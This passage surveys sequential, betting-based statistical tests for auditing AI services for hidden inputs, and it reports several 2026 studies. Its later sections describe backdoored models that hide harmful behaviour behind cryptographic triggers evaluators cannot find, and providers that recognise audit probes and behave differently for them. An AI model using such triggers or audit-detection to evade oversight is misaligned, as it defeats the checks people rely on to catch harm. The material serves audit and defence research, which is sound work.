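Unlike a conventional audit, an adaptive audit can stop early and change its mix of probes. In *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) measured the effects of these two differences separately. They scored a test by the number of observations plus a penalty for a wrong conclusion, and studied what happens as the penalty grows.

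Stopping early always reduces the expected loss, and when the penalty is large, it cuts the loss of the best fixed plan by at least half, even if the mix of probes never changes. Adapting the mix reduces the loss further, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the penalty, unless one mix is best under every hypothesis. With two hypotheses and two noisy measurements to choose from, Naghshvar and Javidi's bounds imply that stopping early reduces the loss by about 60%, and that choosing the measurements adaptively reduces the remaining loss by about 24%.

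The two gains also depend on each other. Nitinawarat and colleagues found that with two hypotheses and the number of probes fixed in advance, choosing probes adaptively doesn't make errors become rarer any faster, so the auditor can pick the best probe at the start and repeat it. With three hypotheses, adaptive choice can help even when the number is fixed.

In the ten-question example, choosing probes saves an unusually large number of calls because each possible instruction has a different best question. In the limit, it reduces the number of calls by a factor of ten. But if nothing is hidden, it saves no calls, because an auditor who wants to rule out all ten possibilities has to test all ten questions.

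The auditor doesn't have to reconsider the mix after every answer. Naghshvar and Javidi obtained the full gain in the limit with two phases. The auditor first uses probes that together separate all pairs of hypotheses, then follows Chernoff's rule. This could suit an auditor who sends queries in batches.

Sometimes the auditor also wants to know which hidden input is responsible, and some mistakes may be worse than others. For example, an audit might conclude that stored memory affects the answers when nothing is hidden, or when the cause is a routing decision. The probes that best rule out the first mistake may do little to rule out the second. Hsu and Wang (2024), in *Tradeoffs among Action Taking Policies Matter in Active Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, proved that such trade-offs can arise only between errors that lead to the same wrong conclusion. An auditor who mainly wants to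 avoid accusing an innocent provider should therefore give more calls to the probes that best distinguish stored memory from no hidden input. Hsu and Wang also allow for limits on how often the auditor can use each data source, and for sources that are only sometimes available. Like Nitinawarat and colleagues, they add some exploration to the rule.

### An adaptive audit of poor performance

Developers evaluating AI systems often write only 10 to 50 test cases and pick new ones in response to earlier failures. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what an auditor can conclude from such a search. They studied poor performance rather than hidden inputs. They looked for a failure mode, meaning a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a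 threshold.

They test two opposed null hypotheses at the same time:

- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search will settle on a failure mode within a set number of observations, called the budget, and stay there. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

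Both null hypotheses can be false. If the system has a failure mode but the search is too weak to find it, the auditor can correctly conclude that the system passed, although it isn't reliable. Zhou and colleagues proved that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided the search always eventually finds a failure mode if one exists. Since the two null hypotheses can't both be true, the auditor can test each at 5% and keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

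The simplest of their e-processes compares two levels of accuracy. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 70%. The factors are

factor for a wrong answer = 0.30 / 0.15 = 2

factor for a correct answer = 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82

If accuracy is at least 85% in every subgroup the auditor could choose, the expected factor is at most 1, whichever subgroup the auditor picks next. Five wrong answers in a row are enough to reject the null hypothesis. A second version replaces the 70% with an estimate from earlier answers.

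The other two versions allow for a slow start. If the first 20 probes all land on easy questions and get correct answers, the evidence falls to 0.02, and the auditor has to recover that loss after finding the failure mode. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the money among bets that start at different times, so that a bet starting at the 21st probe loses nothing on the first 20.

For the auditor's null hypothesis, the bets are reversed, so they are that the accuracy is above the threshold. They can't begin until the budget has run out. Zhou and colleagues proved that before then, no anytime-valid test can reject this hypothesis when it is false with probability greater than alpha, the maximum allowed probability of rejecting it when it is true. This is because a search that is about to succeed can look exactly like one that never will.

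### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated the system's right and wrong answers, so they knew where the failures were. In the faulty versions, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% for the largest fault and 60–77% for the smallest. Accuracy in the other subjects was at or above the threshold of 85%. They ran each setting 100 times, with at most 250 observations and a budget of 40.

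The adaptive auditor used a group of small neural networks to predict each question's score from its text, and retrained them after every observation. It usually chose from the questions with the lowest predicted scores. If it predicted that too few would fall below the threshold, it explored questions where its predictions didn't rule out a low score.

Adaptive searches detected the faults much more often than two strategies fixed in advance. The most powerful test combined estimated accuracy with bets that start at different times. The fixed strategies often passed faulty systems, and Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could mistake a pass for proof of reliability. None of the methods reported a fault when there was none, but the adaptive searches needed more observations to pass a fault-free system. They were better at finding its weakest areas, where ruling out a failure takes more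 evidence.

The second experiment tested a real system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst category. Eleven categories were below the 83% threshold. The same test was the most powerful in 40 repeated audits, and the adaptive auditor learned to sample the least accurate categories most often. A third experiment, with simulated errors in classifying photographs of birds, gave similar results.

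Zhou and colleagues say that their tests can sometimes reach a conclusion with "as few as 20 observations". In their first experiment, they report 15 to 25 for an "oracle" that was given the locations of the failures in advance. An auditor who has to find the failures first will probably need more.

### What carries over to hidden inputs

A system can perform badly without hidden inputs, and a hidden instruction can change its answers without making them worse, so an auditor testing for hidden inputs would have to replace the accuracy threshold with a reference distribution of answers for each question. The model's null hypothesis would then be that the answers to every question follow the reference. The auditor's null hypothesis would be that the search will settle on questions whose answers don't follow it. The argument for validity would stay the same, and spreading bets over different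 starting times would still help. Passing such an audit would still mean only that this search had failed to find a dependence on hidden inputs.

Searching would probably be harder than in a performance audit, where a wrong answer immediately points to a weak area. Half of all answers to the running example's question normally include a cautionary note, so one note is little help in deciding where to look next. The figure of 20 observations doesn't apply here either. Even if the auditor knew the right question, the instruction would have to raise the rate of notes to about 77%, instead of 70%, to bring the average down to 20.

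### The cost of building probes

If probes differ in price, the auditor should compare their growth rates per dollar instead of per probe. Suppose a long task costs $1 per call, and the instruction raises its rate of notes from 50% to 70%. A short question costs 10 cents per call, but the instruction raises its rate only from 50% to 60%. The short question takes 149 calls instead of 36, but the total cost is about $15 instead of $36.

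Some probes also take a lot of effort to create, such as a simulated office in which an agent has to complete a task. In *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, Das and Gupta (2026) studied which probes to build when an evaluator wants to find out which of several known models is behind an interface. They showed that separating every pair of candidates with the least total effort is a weighted set cover problem, in which the chosen sets must together include every item and have the lowest total weight. Here the items are pairs of candidates, each set contains the pairs that one family of probes can separate, and the set's weight is the effort of creating that family.

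The same method could apply to hidden inputs. Suppose the candidates are a hidden instruction, a stored memory, a routing decision, and no hidden input. These four candidates form six pairs.

| Family of probes | Hours to build | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 10 | The instruction from the other three candidates |
| Questions about the user's past | 8 | Memory from the other three candidates |
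| Hard mathematics | 6 | Routing from the other three candidates |
| Simulated office | 15 | All pairs except memory and routing |

The first three families together separate all six pairs and take 24 hours to build. The simulated office and the mathematics questions together also separate all six, and take 21 hours to build. If the auditor only wants to know whether anything is hidden, only the pairs that include "nothing hidden" matter, and the simulated office alone, which takes 15 hours to build, is enough.

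To fill in such a table, the auditor has to sample each candidate's answers before the audit begins. Das and Gupta calculated how many samples guarantee a reliable table. With two candidates, ten yes-or-no questions and a 5% chance of error, their formula requires about 59,000 samples to recognise every question with a shift of 20 percentage points and reject those with less than 10. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the samples come from known systems. The work is purely theoretical, and the auditor can't build the table without being able to list the possible hidden inputs.

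### When the auditor rarely asks some questions

Steering makes it easier to show that some question has the wrong distribution of answers, but harder to say anything about average traffic. Suppose the ten questions are equally common among real users and a regulator asks whether the overall rate of notes is 50%. With the instruction active on one question, the true rate is 52%. An auditor who asks some questions more often than users do has to correct for this by weighting each answer:

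factor = 1 + stake × (question's share of traffic / its share of probes) × (score − 0.5)

An answer scores 1 if it has a note and 0 if it doesn't. If a question makes up 10% of traffic but only 1% of probes, each answer to it is weighted by ten. A single answer without a note would then make the factor negative if the stake were above 0.2. If the auditor asked all the questions equally often, that limit would be 2. The auditor has to fix the stake before drawing the question, so the question probed least relative to its share of traffic limits the stake for all of them.

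If each question gets an equal share of the probes, the auditor needs about 3,700 probes to detect the rise to 52%. If 91% of the probes go to the revealing question and 1% to each of the others, the auditor needs about 34,000. Keeping half of the probes for an equal rotation reduces that to about 6,800. The auditor therefore has to decide at the start whether the audit is about any single question or about average traffic, because favoring the revealing question speeds up the single-question test but slows down the test of average traffic.

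## Tolerances, many channels and continuous monitoring

A betting test can detect smaller and smaller differences the longer it runs, which causes trouble when an auditor leaves it running for months on a live service. Suppose a provider moves its model to new chips, and slightly different rounding raises the share of answers with a cautionary note from 50% to 51%. Nothing is hidden, but the auditor's reference still says 50%. An auditor who bets on 51% gains only 0.0002 nats per probe, so the evidence reaches 20 after about 15,000 probes on average. At 500 probes a day, the auditor accuses an honest provider after about a month. An auditor who has to learn the size of the shift takes more than twice as long, but ends up making the same accusation. (All figures for the running example in this section are calculated, not measured.)

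### A null hypothesis with a tolerance

To avoid this, the auditor can agree in advance to treat small deviations as harmless. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the rate of notes stays between 45% and 55%. An auditor who suspects a rate of 70% then bets against the upper edge of that range instead of its centre:

factor for a note = 0.70 / 0.55 = 1.27

factor for no note = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

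The average factor is 1 if the rate is exactly 55% and less than 1 if it is lower. As long as the rate stays at or below 55%, it can therefore drift from day to day without raising the false alarm rate above alpha. To detect rates below 45% as well, the auditor puts half the money on a similar bet in the other direction.

The tolerance in Richter and colleagues' comparison of two models works the same way. If the models differ by at most ε, the factor averages at most 1 + ε. Dividing it by e^ε, which is at least 1 + ε, keeps the average at or below 1.

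A tolerance makes the test slower, especially when the real rate is just outside the permitted range. The table's figures are for an auditor who bets on the real rate and only in the upward direction.

| Real rate of notes | Average probes, exact null of 50% | Average probes, tolerance up to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,000 | Within the tolerance |
| 56% | 415 | 14,800 |
| 60% | 149 | 590 |
| 70% | 36 | 64 |

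The growth rate depends roughly on the square of the distance between the true rate and the nearest rate the null hypothesis allows. A rate of 56% is one percentage point outside the tolerance, so detecting it takes about as long as detecting 51% with the exact null. The tolerance can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as an instruction that reaches a tenth of users and so raises the overall rate to just 52%.

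### Stopping in favour of the provider

With a tolerance, the auditor can also conclude that a system complies. Without one, this is impossible, because a rate of 50.001% would produce almost the same answers as a rate of exactly 50%, however many probes the auditor sends. To show that the rate is below 55%, the auditor takes 55% or higher as the null hypothesis and bets on 50%. The factors are then 0.91 for a note and 1.11 for no note. If the real rate is 50%, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis after about 600 probes on average. Detecting a rate of 70% takes only 64, because 70% is 15 points from the edge of the tolerance, compared with five for 50%. Showing that the rate is also above 45% requires another bet and more probes.

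In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured how many queries an audit needs to reach either conclusion. They audited small neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using two standard datasets, Adult and the American Community Survey (ACS). In one kind of audit, a model complied if its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by at most 5 percentage points. In the other, the same limit applied to the rates among people who actually earned more than $50,000.

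After each query, their software found the pair of rates outside the tolerance and the pair inside it that best fitted the results so far. It then divided the likelihood of the results under the outside pair by their likelihood under the inside pair. The audit rejected the model if this ratio reached 16 and accepted it if the ratio fell to 0.21. If neither happened within 4,000 queries, or before the records ran out, the audit was inconclusive. The researchers ran each audit 20 times.

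| Group and dataset | Real gap, in percentage points | Average queries | Rejected | Accepted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Adult | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone, ACS | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| High earners, Adult | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| High earners, ACS | 2.0 | 2,711 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| High earners, ACS, briefly trained model | 0.9 | 1,257 | 10% | 90% | 0% |

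The averages include audits that ran until the limit, so the difficult cases would have taken longer without it. For comparison, Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran audits that always used the full budget, and these gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. The comparison is unfair for high earners in the Adult data, because the full-budget audit checked all 3,362 relevant records and so couldn't be wrong.

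Access to the model's raw scores reduced the number of queries in the second row from 2,349 to 708. But it didn't help consistently, and audits of high earners in the ACS data were mostly inconclusive with raw scores. The gap between groups in raw scores can also differ from the gap in final decisions, so these audits don't directly test the original limit.

The thresholds of 16 and 0.21 come from Wald's formulas for a 5% false alarm rate and 20% missed detections, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their test achieves those error rates. The software calculates the best-fitting rates from the same answers it tests, so the ratio isn't a fair bet. An auditor who draws each record at random from the whole dataset could restore the guarantee by predicting each answer from earlier ones and using those predictions in place of the best-fitting rates outside the tolerance. The best fit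 inside the tolerance can stay in the denominator, because it can only make the ratio smaller than the one from a fair bet against the true rates.

### Combining evidence from many channels

An auditor may suspect many channels through which a hidden input could reach the model, such as memory stores, caches and routing rules. If the auditor tests 20 channels separately, each at an alpha of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%.

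The auditor can instead average the 20 e-values and reject when the average reaches 20. If no channel matters, the expected average is at most 1, even if the channels influence one another. Averaging splits the money equally, as with the ten questions in the previous section, so if only one channel matters, its e-value has to reach about 400 instead of 20. Because e-values grow by multiplication, this only doubles the wait, from 36 to 73 probes on that channel. But if each probe tests just one channel, the auditor needs about 1,460 probes in total.

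When many channels each give weak evidence, multiplying their e-values works better than averaging them, provided that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the earlier answers were in any channel. If the instruction affects all 20 channels, the auditor can treat their answers as one long sequence and reject after about 36 answers in total, or two rounds. But with the factors of 1.4 and 0.6, the product grows on average only if at least 11 of the 20 channels are affected.

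Multiplying can also raise the false alarm rate if channels share data. Suppose two tests score the same answer for the same cautionary note. Their combined factor is 1.96 for a note and 0.36 for no note. This averages 1.16 when nothing is hidden, so the auditor would make money on average from an honest system.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, proposed putting half the money on the average and half on the product. They compared this with each method alone and with the usual method of watching the strongest stream and raising its threshold to k/alpha, where k is the number of streams. The table shows how the leading terms of their upper bounds on the expected stopping time grow when k is large and alpha is small.

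| Method | One stream is abnormal | All streams are abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest stream | ln(1/alpha) + ln k | ln(1/alpha) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/alpha) + ln k | ln(1/alpha) |
| Product | ln(1/alpha) + k ln k | (1/k) × ln(1/alpha) |
| Half average, half product | ln(1/alpha) + ln k | (1/k) × ln(1/alpha) |

The full formula for the product also includes a term for learning how to bet, part of which doesn't shrink as the number of streams grows. The factor of 1/k therefore appears in full only when alpha is extremely small.

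In simulations with 250 streams and an alpha of 1%, when only a few streams were abnormal, the average did well but the product hadn't rejected after 1,000 steps. When 30% of the streams were abnormal, all four methods took roughly 140 to 200 steps. At 75%, the product and the half-and-half method finished first, within about 50 steps. Each step used one observation from every stream, so an auditor paying per query would have needed to buy up to 12,500 queries even in this last case.

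Bharti and colleagues also audited ConceptCLIP, a medical image model, on ten kinds of images. Its predictions were off by at least 5 percentage points on average for eight of them, and the product and the half-and-half method detected this fastest. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, the average and the strongest-stream method were fastest. The half-and-half method came close to the best in both cases. In the running example, it would need about 81 probes on a single affected channel instead of 73, a small increase worth accepting when the auditor doesn't know how many channels are affected.

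### Controlling the share of false discoveries

These combined tests can show that at least one channel matters, but not which. An auditor who wants a list of suspect channels can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the list that is wrong. A rule known as e-BH finds the longest list of channels in which every e-value is at least

number of channels tested / (length of the list × alpha)

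With 20 channels and an alpha of 5%, a list of one channel requires an e-value of 400. A list of four requires an e-value of at least 100 for each channel, which takes about 56 probes per affected channel.

The rule works because a clean channel needs a larger e-value to join a shorter list. A clean channel on a list of k channels makes up 1/k of the list and has an e-value of at least 20/(k × alpha), so its share is at most alpha/20 times its e-value. Since a clean channel's expected e-value is at most 1, each one adds at most alpha/20 to the expected share of errors, and 20 of them add at most alpha. This holds even when the channels influence one another.

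The auditor has to use each channel's e-value at the moment the audit stops, not the highest value the channel reached, because a past maximum isn't an e-value. The rule controls only the average proportion of errors, so a particular list may contain more than 5% errors.

### When the hidden input arrives midway

Suppose the provider adds the instruction after the auditor's first 1,000 probes. Until then nothing is hidden, and each probe reduces the logarithm of the evidence by 0.087 on average. By the time of the change, the evidence has typically fallen to about 10^−38. Because the evidence must recover from that level, the auditor needs about 1,100 further probes to reject, instead of 36.

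Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solved this problem by starting a new bet with one unit of money before every probe and adding up the value of all the bets. One of these bets begins just after the change, so it has lost nothing on earlier answers. If all the bets use the same factor, the auditor has to store only one number:

new total = factor × (old total + 1)

The total starts at zero. If the first four answers are a note, no note, a note and a note, the factors of 1.4 and 0.6 bring it to 1.4, 1.44, 3.42 and 6.18.

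The auditor adds one unit of money for each probe, so when nothing is hidden, the expected total after n probes is n, and the total will eventually cross any threshold. The guarantee is therefore about how long a false alarm takes. Shin and colleagues proved that with a threshold of A, the average run length (the average number of probes until a false alarm) is at least A. This holds because the total is at least A when the alarm sounds, but on average it can't exceed the number of units the auditor has put in.

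They tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average loss of one point or worse as normal, and looked for a change to an average win of more than one point. With a threshold of 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

### False alarms and delay

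A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before detecting a real change. At 100 probes a day, an auditor who accepts one false alarm a year on average sets the threshold at 36,500. The average delay in the running example is then at most about 130 probes. Allowing only one false alarm every ten years adds 28 probes, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Ramdas worked out the conditions under which a single detector can achieve the best possible delay for every kind of change. In the limit of rare false alarms, that delay is the logarithm of the average run length divided by the growth rate.

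A detector with an average run length of a year can still raise a false alarm much sooner. It could raise one immediately half the time and otherwise wait two years. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) rules this out for detectors that add up restarted bets by showing that their chance of a false alarm within the first m probes is at most m/A. In the example, the chance is at most 8.2% in the first 30 days, but the bound reaches 100% after a year.

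An auditor who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor can give each new bet a smaller initial stake than the last, so that the stakes never add up to more than one unit. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay then depends on when the change happens. The table uses a stake of 1/(n × (n + 1)) for the bet that begins at probe n.

| Method | False alarm guarantee | Delay if the change follows 1,000 probes | Delay if it follows 10,000 probes |
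|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | At most 5% ever | 1,100 | 10,600 |
| New bets with shrinking stakes | At most 5% ever | 204 | 260 |
| New bets with full stakes | At least 36,500 probes on average until a false alarm | 128 | 128 |

The delays are approximate. For a monitor that can lead to a public accusation, the lifetime guarantee may be worth the extra probes. An auditor who only wants to know when to investigate further would probably prefer full stakes.

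Restarting works with tolerances too. The factors of 1.27 and 0.67 average at most 1 while the rate of notes stays at or below 55%, so harmless drift within that limit doesn't make false alarms more frequent than the guarantee allows. The tolerance raises the delay in detecting a shift to 70% from about 128 probes to 223. Shin and colleagues also list comparisons of two data streams among the tests an auditor can restart, so the method can be used to monitor two accounts. Detecting the opposite change, from different distributions to equal ones, is much harder, and they knew of no powerful test for it. An auditor who wants to confirm that a provider has removed a hidden instruction would do better to test whether the difference is now within a tolerance.

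### Learning what to monitor

All these bets require the auditor to know what normal answers look like. In their work on monitoring by betting, Zhou and colleagues replaced this knowledge with a calibration set, a small sample collected before monitoring starts. Before each new observation, their software guesses when the stream might have changed and trains a classifier to separate earlier observations from later ones. The classifier then scores the new observation, and the software multiplies the old total plus one by

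1 + 0.5 × (score of the new observation − average score of the calibration set)

The researchers tried describing the data to the classifier with embeddings of the text or images, with features extracted from those embeddings, and with yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the embedding-based and question-based detectors. For comparison, the researchers also ran monitors that measured a fixed property throughout. All the monitors used a calibration set of 30.

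In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based detector found the change faster than any other method that wasn't given the true direction of the change, and it was only slightly slower than a monitor that was. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the right topic was slow, which suggests that knowing what will change isn't enough if the auditor measures it badly. With bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the ensemble was fastest and the question-based detector was second.

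The most relevant experiment used clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive detectors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. The ensemble and the embedding-based detector were the fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the change, since they showed that doctors had become less likely to restructure drafts or remove unnecessary material. Rheumatologists who used the system reported similar improvements.

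The false alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 observations were enough in their experiments, but reusing so few for months could be risky. In the running example, 30 answers from an honest system contain 12 notes or fewer 18% of the time. An auditor who saw 12, took 40% as the normal rate and kept betting on notes with a stake of 0.5 would raise a false alarm within 400 probes on average, even with a threshold of 1,000. A larger calibration set or a wider tolerance reduces this risk.

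These experiments also monitored streams in which the inputs could change. Drafted notes might change because a hospital has started treating different patients, even if there is no hidden input. An auditor who wants to detect hidden inputs should therefore run the monitor on answers to a fixed set of prompts, sent in fresh sessions throughout.

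## What these tests cannot detect

Suppose an auditor sends one question 5,000 times and finds cautionary notes in half of the answers, as the reference distribution predicts. The evidence never reaches the threshold. The auditor has learned something about that question, because its true rate of notes is probably within 1.4 percentage points of 50%. The result gives little information about other questions, other features of the answers, other accounts or other weeks, and it doesn't certify that the log is complete. (The figures for invented examples below are calculated, not measured.)

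Passing the test is good evidence that a system has no hidden input only if the test would probably have caught one. Suppose one system in ten has a hidden input, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the systems that don't. If the test detects 90% of hidden inputs, a system that passes has a 1.2% chance of having one. If it detects only 20%, the chance is 8.6%, not much lower than the 10% before the audit. Auditors seldom know the detection rate, because it depends on a hidden input they haven't seen.

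| Why the test may not reject | Example | What could reveal the hidden input |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden input is inactive | An agent's private notes had no measurable effect on calculator tasks | Tasks that need the notes |
| It never changes | An instruction is in every call, and the auditor compares two accounts | A reference distribution |
| It is rare | A routing fault affects 0.8% of requests | More probes, or a good guess at what triggers it |
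| The auditor never creates the right conditions | The Claude Code bug of March 2026 began only after a session had been idle for an hour | Long sessions with pauses |
| The auditor scores the wrong feature | An instruction recommends one company's products, and the auditor measures toxicity | A classifier that reads whole answers |

Good practice can cause the fourth problem. Tests against a reference distribution require a fresh session for every probe, so an auditor who runs them correctly will never encounter a bug that occurs only in old sessions.

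### The arithmetic of rarity

If a hidden condition holds in a share e of probes, independently each time, the chance of meeting it at least once in m probes is 1 − (1 − e)^m. To raise that chance to 1 − h, the auditor needs about

m = ln(1/h) / e

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of probes needed to meet a condition at least once. If the condition is met in 0.1% of probes, a 95% chance takes 2,996 probes and a 99% chance takes 4,606. Conversely, if the auditor would recognise an affected answer on sight and finds none in 3,000 probes, the condition probably holds in less than 0.1% of probes.

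An auditor cannot recognise most affected answers by reading them. If the instruction in the running example is active in 0.1% of calls, the overall rate of cautionary notes rises only from 50% to 50.02%, and an auditor who knows the reference distribution needs about 37 million probes to detect the difference. Replaying calls with their recorded seeds greatly reduces this number. If honest replays never differ from the log, 15,000 replays give a 95% chance of at least one mismatch, but if they differ 1% of the time, the auditor needs more than 1.6 million on average.

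Probes from the same account may not be independent. Suppose the provider adds a withheld instruction to one account in 1,000 and leaves it there. An auditor who sends 3,000 probes from a single account has a 0.1% chance of encountering it, because the instruction affects either all of the probes or none. The auditor needs about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance.

### Limits on testing from the outside

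Srivastava mainly studies a related problem, which is how well tests before release can predict a model's risk in use. The model in the paper has an internal switch that the visible input sets. It answers exactly as a safe model would when the switch is off, but gives harmful answers when the switch is on. In one of the paper's examples, the makers of a self-driving car tested it mostly on clear roads, but its owner lives where it snows, so the trigger, snow, is rare in the tests and common in use.

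An evaluator who draws test inputs at random and sees only the answers can't reliably tell the safe model from the unsafe one until a trigger turns up. Let e be the share of triggers in the tests, d their share in use, and L the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary answers. Srivastava proves that for one of the two models, any estimate of the risk is wrong on average by at least

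(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose triggers make up 0.01% of test inputs but half of the inputs in use, and that triggered answers are always harmful and other answers never are. The real risk is then either 0% or 50%. After 1,000 tests, the formula gives an average error of at least 11 percentage points.

The second theorem is about an evaluator who chooses each query based on earlier answers. The triggers are a random share e of all possible inputs and have nothing in common, so every new query has the same chance e of hitting one, however the evaluator picks it. The average error is at least (e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e). With 0.1% triggers, 100 queries and the largest possible L, this lower bound is only about 0.02 percentage points. Randomly scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in the tests, so the theorem doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator can miss a large risk.

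Srivastava uses cryptography for this. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only if one part of the input is the function's value for the other part. Someone with the key can make every input the model receives in use a trigger, while an evaluator who can only guess will almost certainly never find one. The result assumes that such functions exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the evaluator can't calculate the function even in the easy direction, since that would be enough to construct a trigger.

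In the fourth result, the evaluator can look inside the model with an imperfect detector of whether the switch is on. The number of samples needed then no longer depends on how rare triggers are in the tests. If the detector is right 90% of the time, both when the switch is on and when it is off, the formula gives about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the evaluator also needs samples of inputs from actual use. If they could score the model's answers to those inputs directly, about 740 samples would be enough without any detector.

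The paper is a single-author preprint and contains some errors. The white-box theorem relies on correcting for the detector's mistakes, but the correction doesn't work as printed. If triggers make up 10% of inputs and are always harmful, and the detector is right 90% of the time, the corrected estimate of harm on triggered inputs is 56% instead of 100%. An extension of the adaptive theorem to outputs that differ only partly gives a bound of zero where it should match the original theorem. The passive bound and the arithmetic of rarity follow from standard arguments and don't depend on either step.

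### What carries over to withheld inputs

The switch in these theorems depends only on the visible input, so it is a hidden trigger rather than a hidden input, and the null hypothesis is true.

The argument behind the passive result carries over almost unchanged. Suppose a withheld instruction reaches a random share e of the auditor's probes, and all other answers follow the reference distribution. Unless at least one probe is affected, the auditor's data look exactly as they would with nothing hidden. The chance of a rejection within m probes is therefore at most

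alpha × (1 − e)^m + 1 − (1 − e)^m

If an instruction withheld from the logs is present in only 0.1% of calls, a test with 100 probes and an alpha of 5% has at most a 14% chance of raising an alarm. This limit applies to any test of those answers, sequential or not.

The adaptive result applies only partly here. If the provider's server randomly selects which calls receive the instruction, the choice of question can't change the odds of encountering it, and no special construction is needed. But if the selection depends on the topic of the request, an auditor who guesses the topic can encounter the instruction on the first probe.

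Most of the documented cases described at the start were not as well hidden as the paper's worst case. An auditor can search for patterns such as the sticky routing of 2025 or the single topic that set off the original safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Srivastava also points out that the theorems are about constructed worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

Withheld inputs are easier to find than triggers in one respect, because repeating an identical prompt can bring a different server, memory or instruction, but can't change whether the prompt contains a trigger. They are harder to find in another respect, because the auditor can't type them. The cryptographic result needs an elaborate function because the evaluator can type any input, including a trigger, but a provider can keep a withheld input out of an audit without cryptography.

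### Audits that a provider can recognise

Everything above assumes that some of the auditor's probes meet the hidden condition. If the provider can tell which queries come from an auditor and leaves the instruction out of those, no probe will meet it. The chance of a rejection then stays at or below alpha, however many probes the auditor sends.

The audited system may differ from the one that users meet, even if nobody intends to deceive. A new test account has no stored memories, so an auditor who uses only new accounts learns nothing about personalisation. Audit questions also rarely resemble the long, messy conversations that are common among users of coding assistants.

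One answer, proposed by Rinberg and colleagues, is to audit ordinary traffic by replaying calls picked at random from a log that the provider can no longer change. When the provider answered those calls, nobody knew which ones the auditor would pick, so it couldn't give them special treatment.

Auditing with ordinary traffic also has disadvantages. Users' conversations are private, and because prompts seldom repeat, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model. A rare condition is as rare in the auditor's sample as in the traffic. A sensible audit would probably combine random calls from the log with probes that target suspected conditions, and include both in the evidence.

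Replaying ordinary traffic would also defeat the cryptographic construction, at least partly. The trigger is in the visible input, so it would be in the log, and the auditor would replay it without knowing the key. The replay would match because nothing is missing from the log, but someone who read the answer could see that it was harmful.

### Planting a known dependency

The auditor can check whether a test is able to detect anything by running a positive control, in which a known hidden dependency is planted for the test to find. In the running example, the auditor might ask the provider to add an instruction about cautionary notes to a few hundred calls and leave it out of the log. If the test doesn't reject, its earlier failure to reject on the real system is very little evidence that the system has no hidden dependency.

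*The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) audits a different kind of forbidden dependence. Many language models process text from left to right, so the internal values at one position should never depend on later words. Programming errors can break this rule and let the model partly see the words it has to predict, which makes it look better in development than it is.

The audit runs the model on two texts that differ only in the last token, then compares the internal values at all earlier positions, layer by layer. In a correct model, the difference is exactly zero. As a positive control, the researchers added a leak to one layer at a time, testing eight kinds of fault at three depths, for 24 trials per model. Across eight public models, the audit found all 192 faults and identified the right layer each time. Engineers usually check the attention mask, a setting that blocks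 later words, but that check found none of the faults because they left the mask unchanged.

The audit then returned a difference of zero at every layer for three further models, all from the Falcon-H1 family. These would have counted as clean results, but the positive control failed in all 24 trials for each model. Kim and colleagues found that the models, as loaded on their computer, produced the same output for every input. They attributed this to a loading failure rather than the models' design and drew no conclusion about whether the models were correct. They now accept a clean verdict only if the positive control succeeds on the same loaded copy.

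An audit for hidden inputs could fail in similar ways. The switch that should turn the memory on and off may do nothing, a cache may return the same stored answer to every probe, or the scoring software may give every answer the same score. In each case the evidence stays near 1 or shrinks, as it might with an honest provider.

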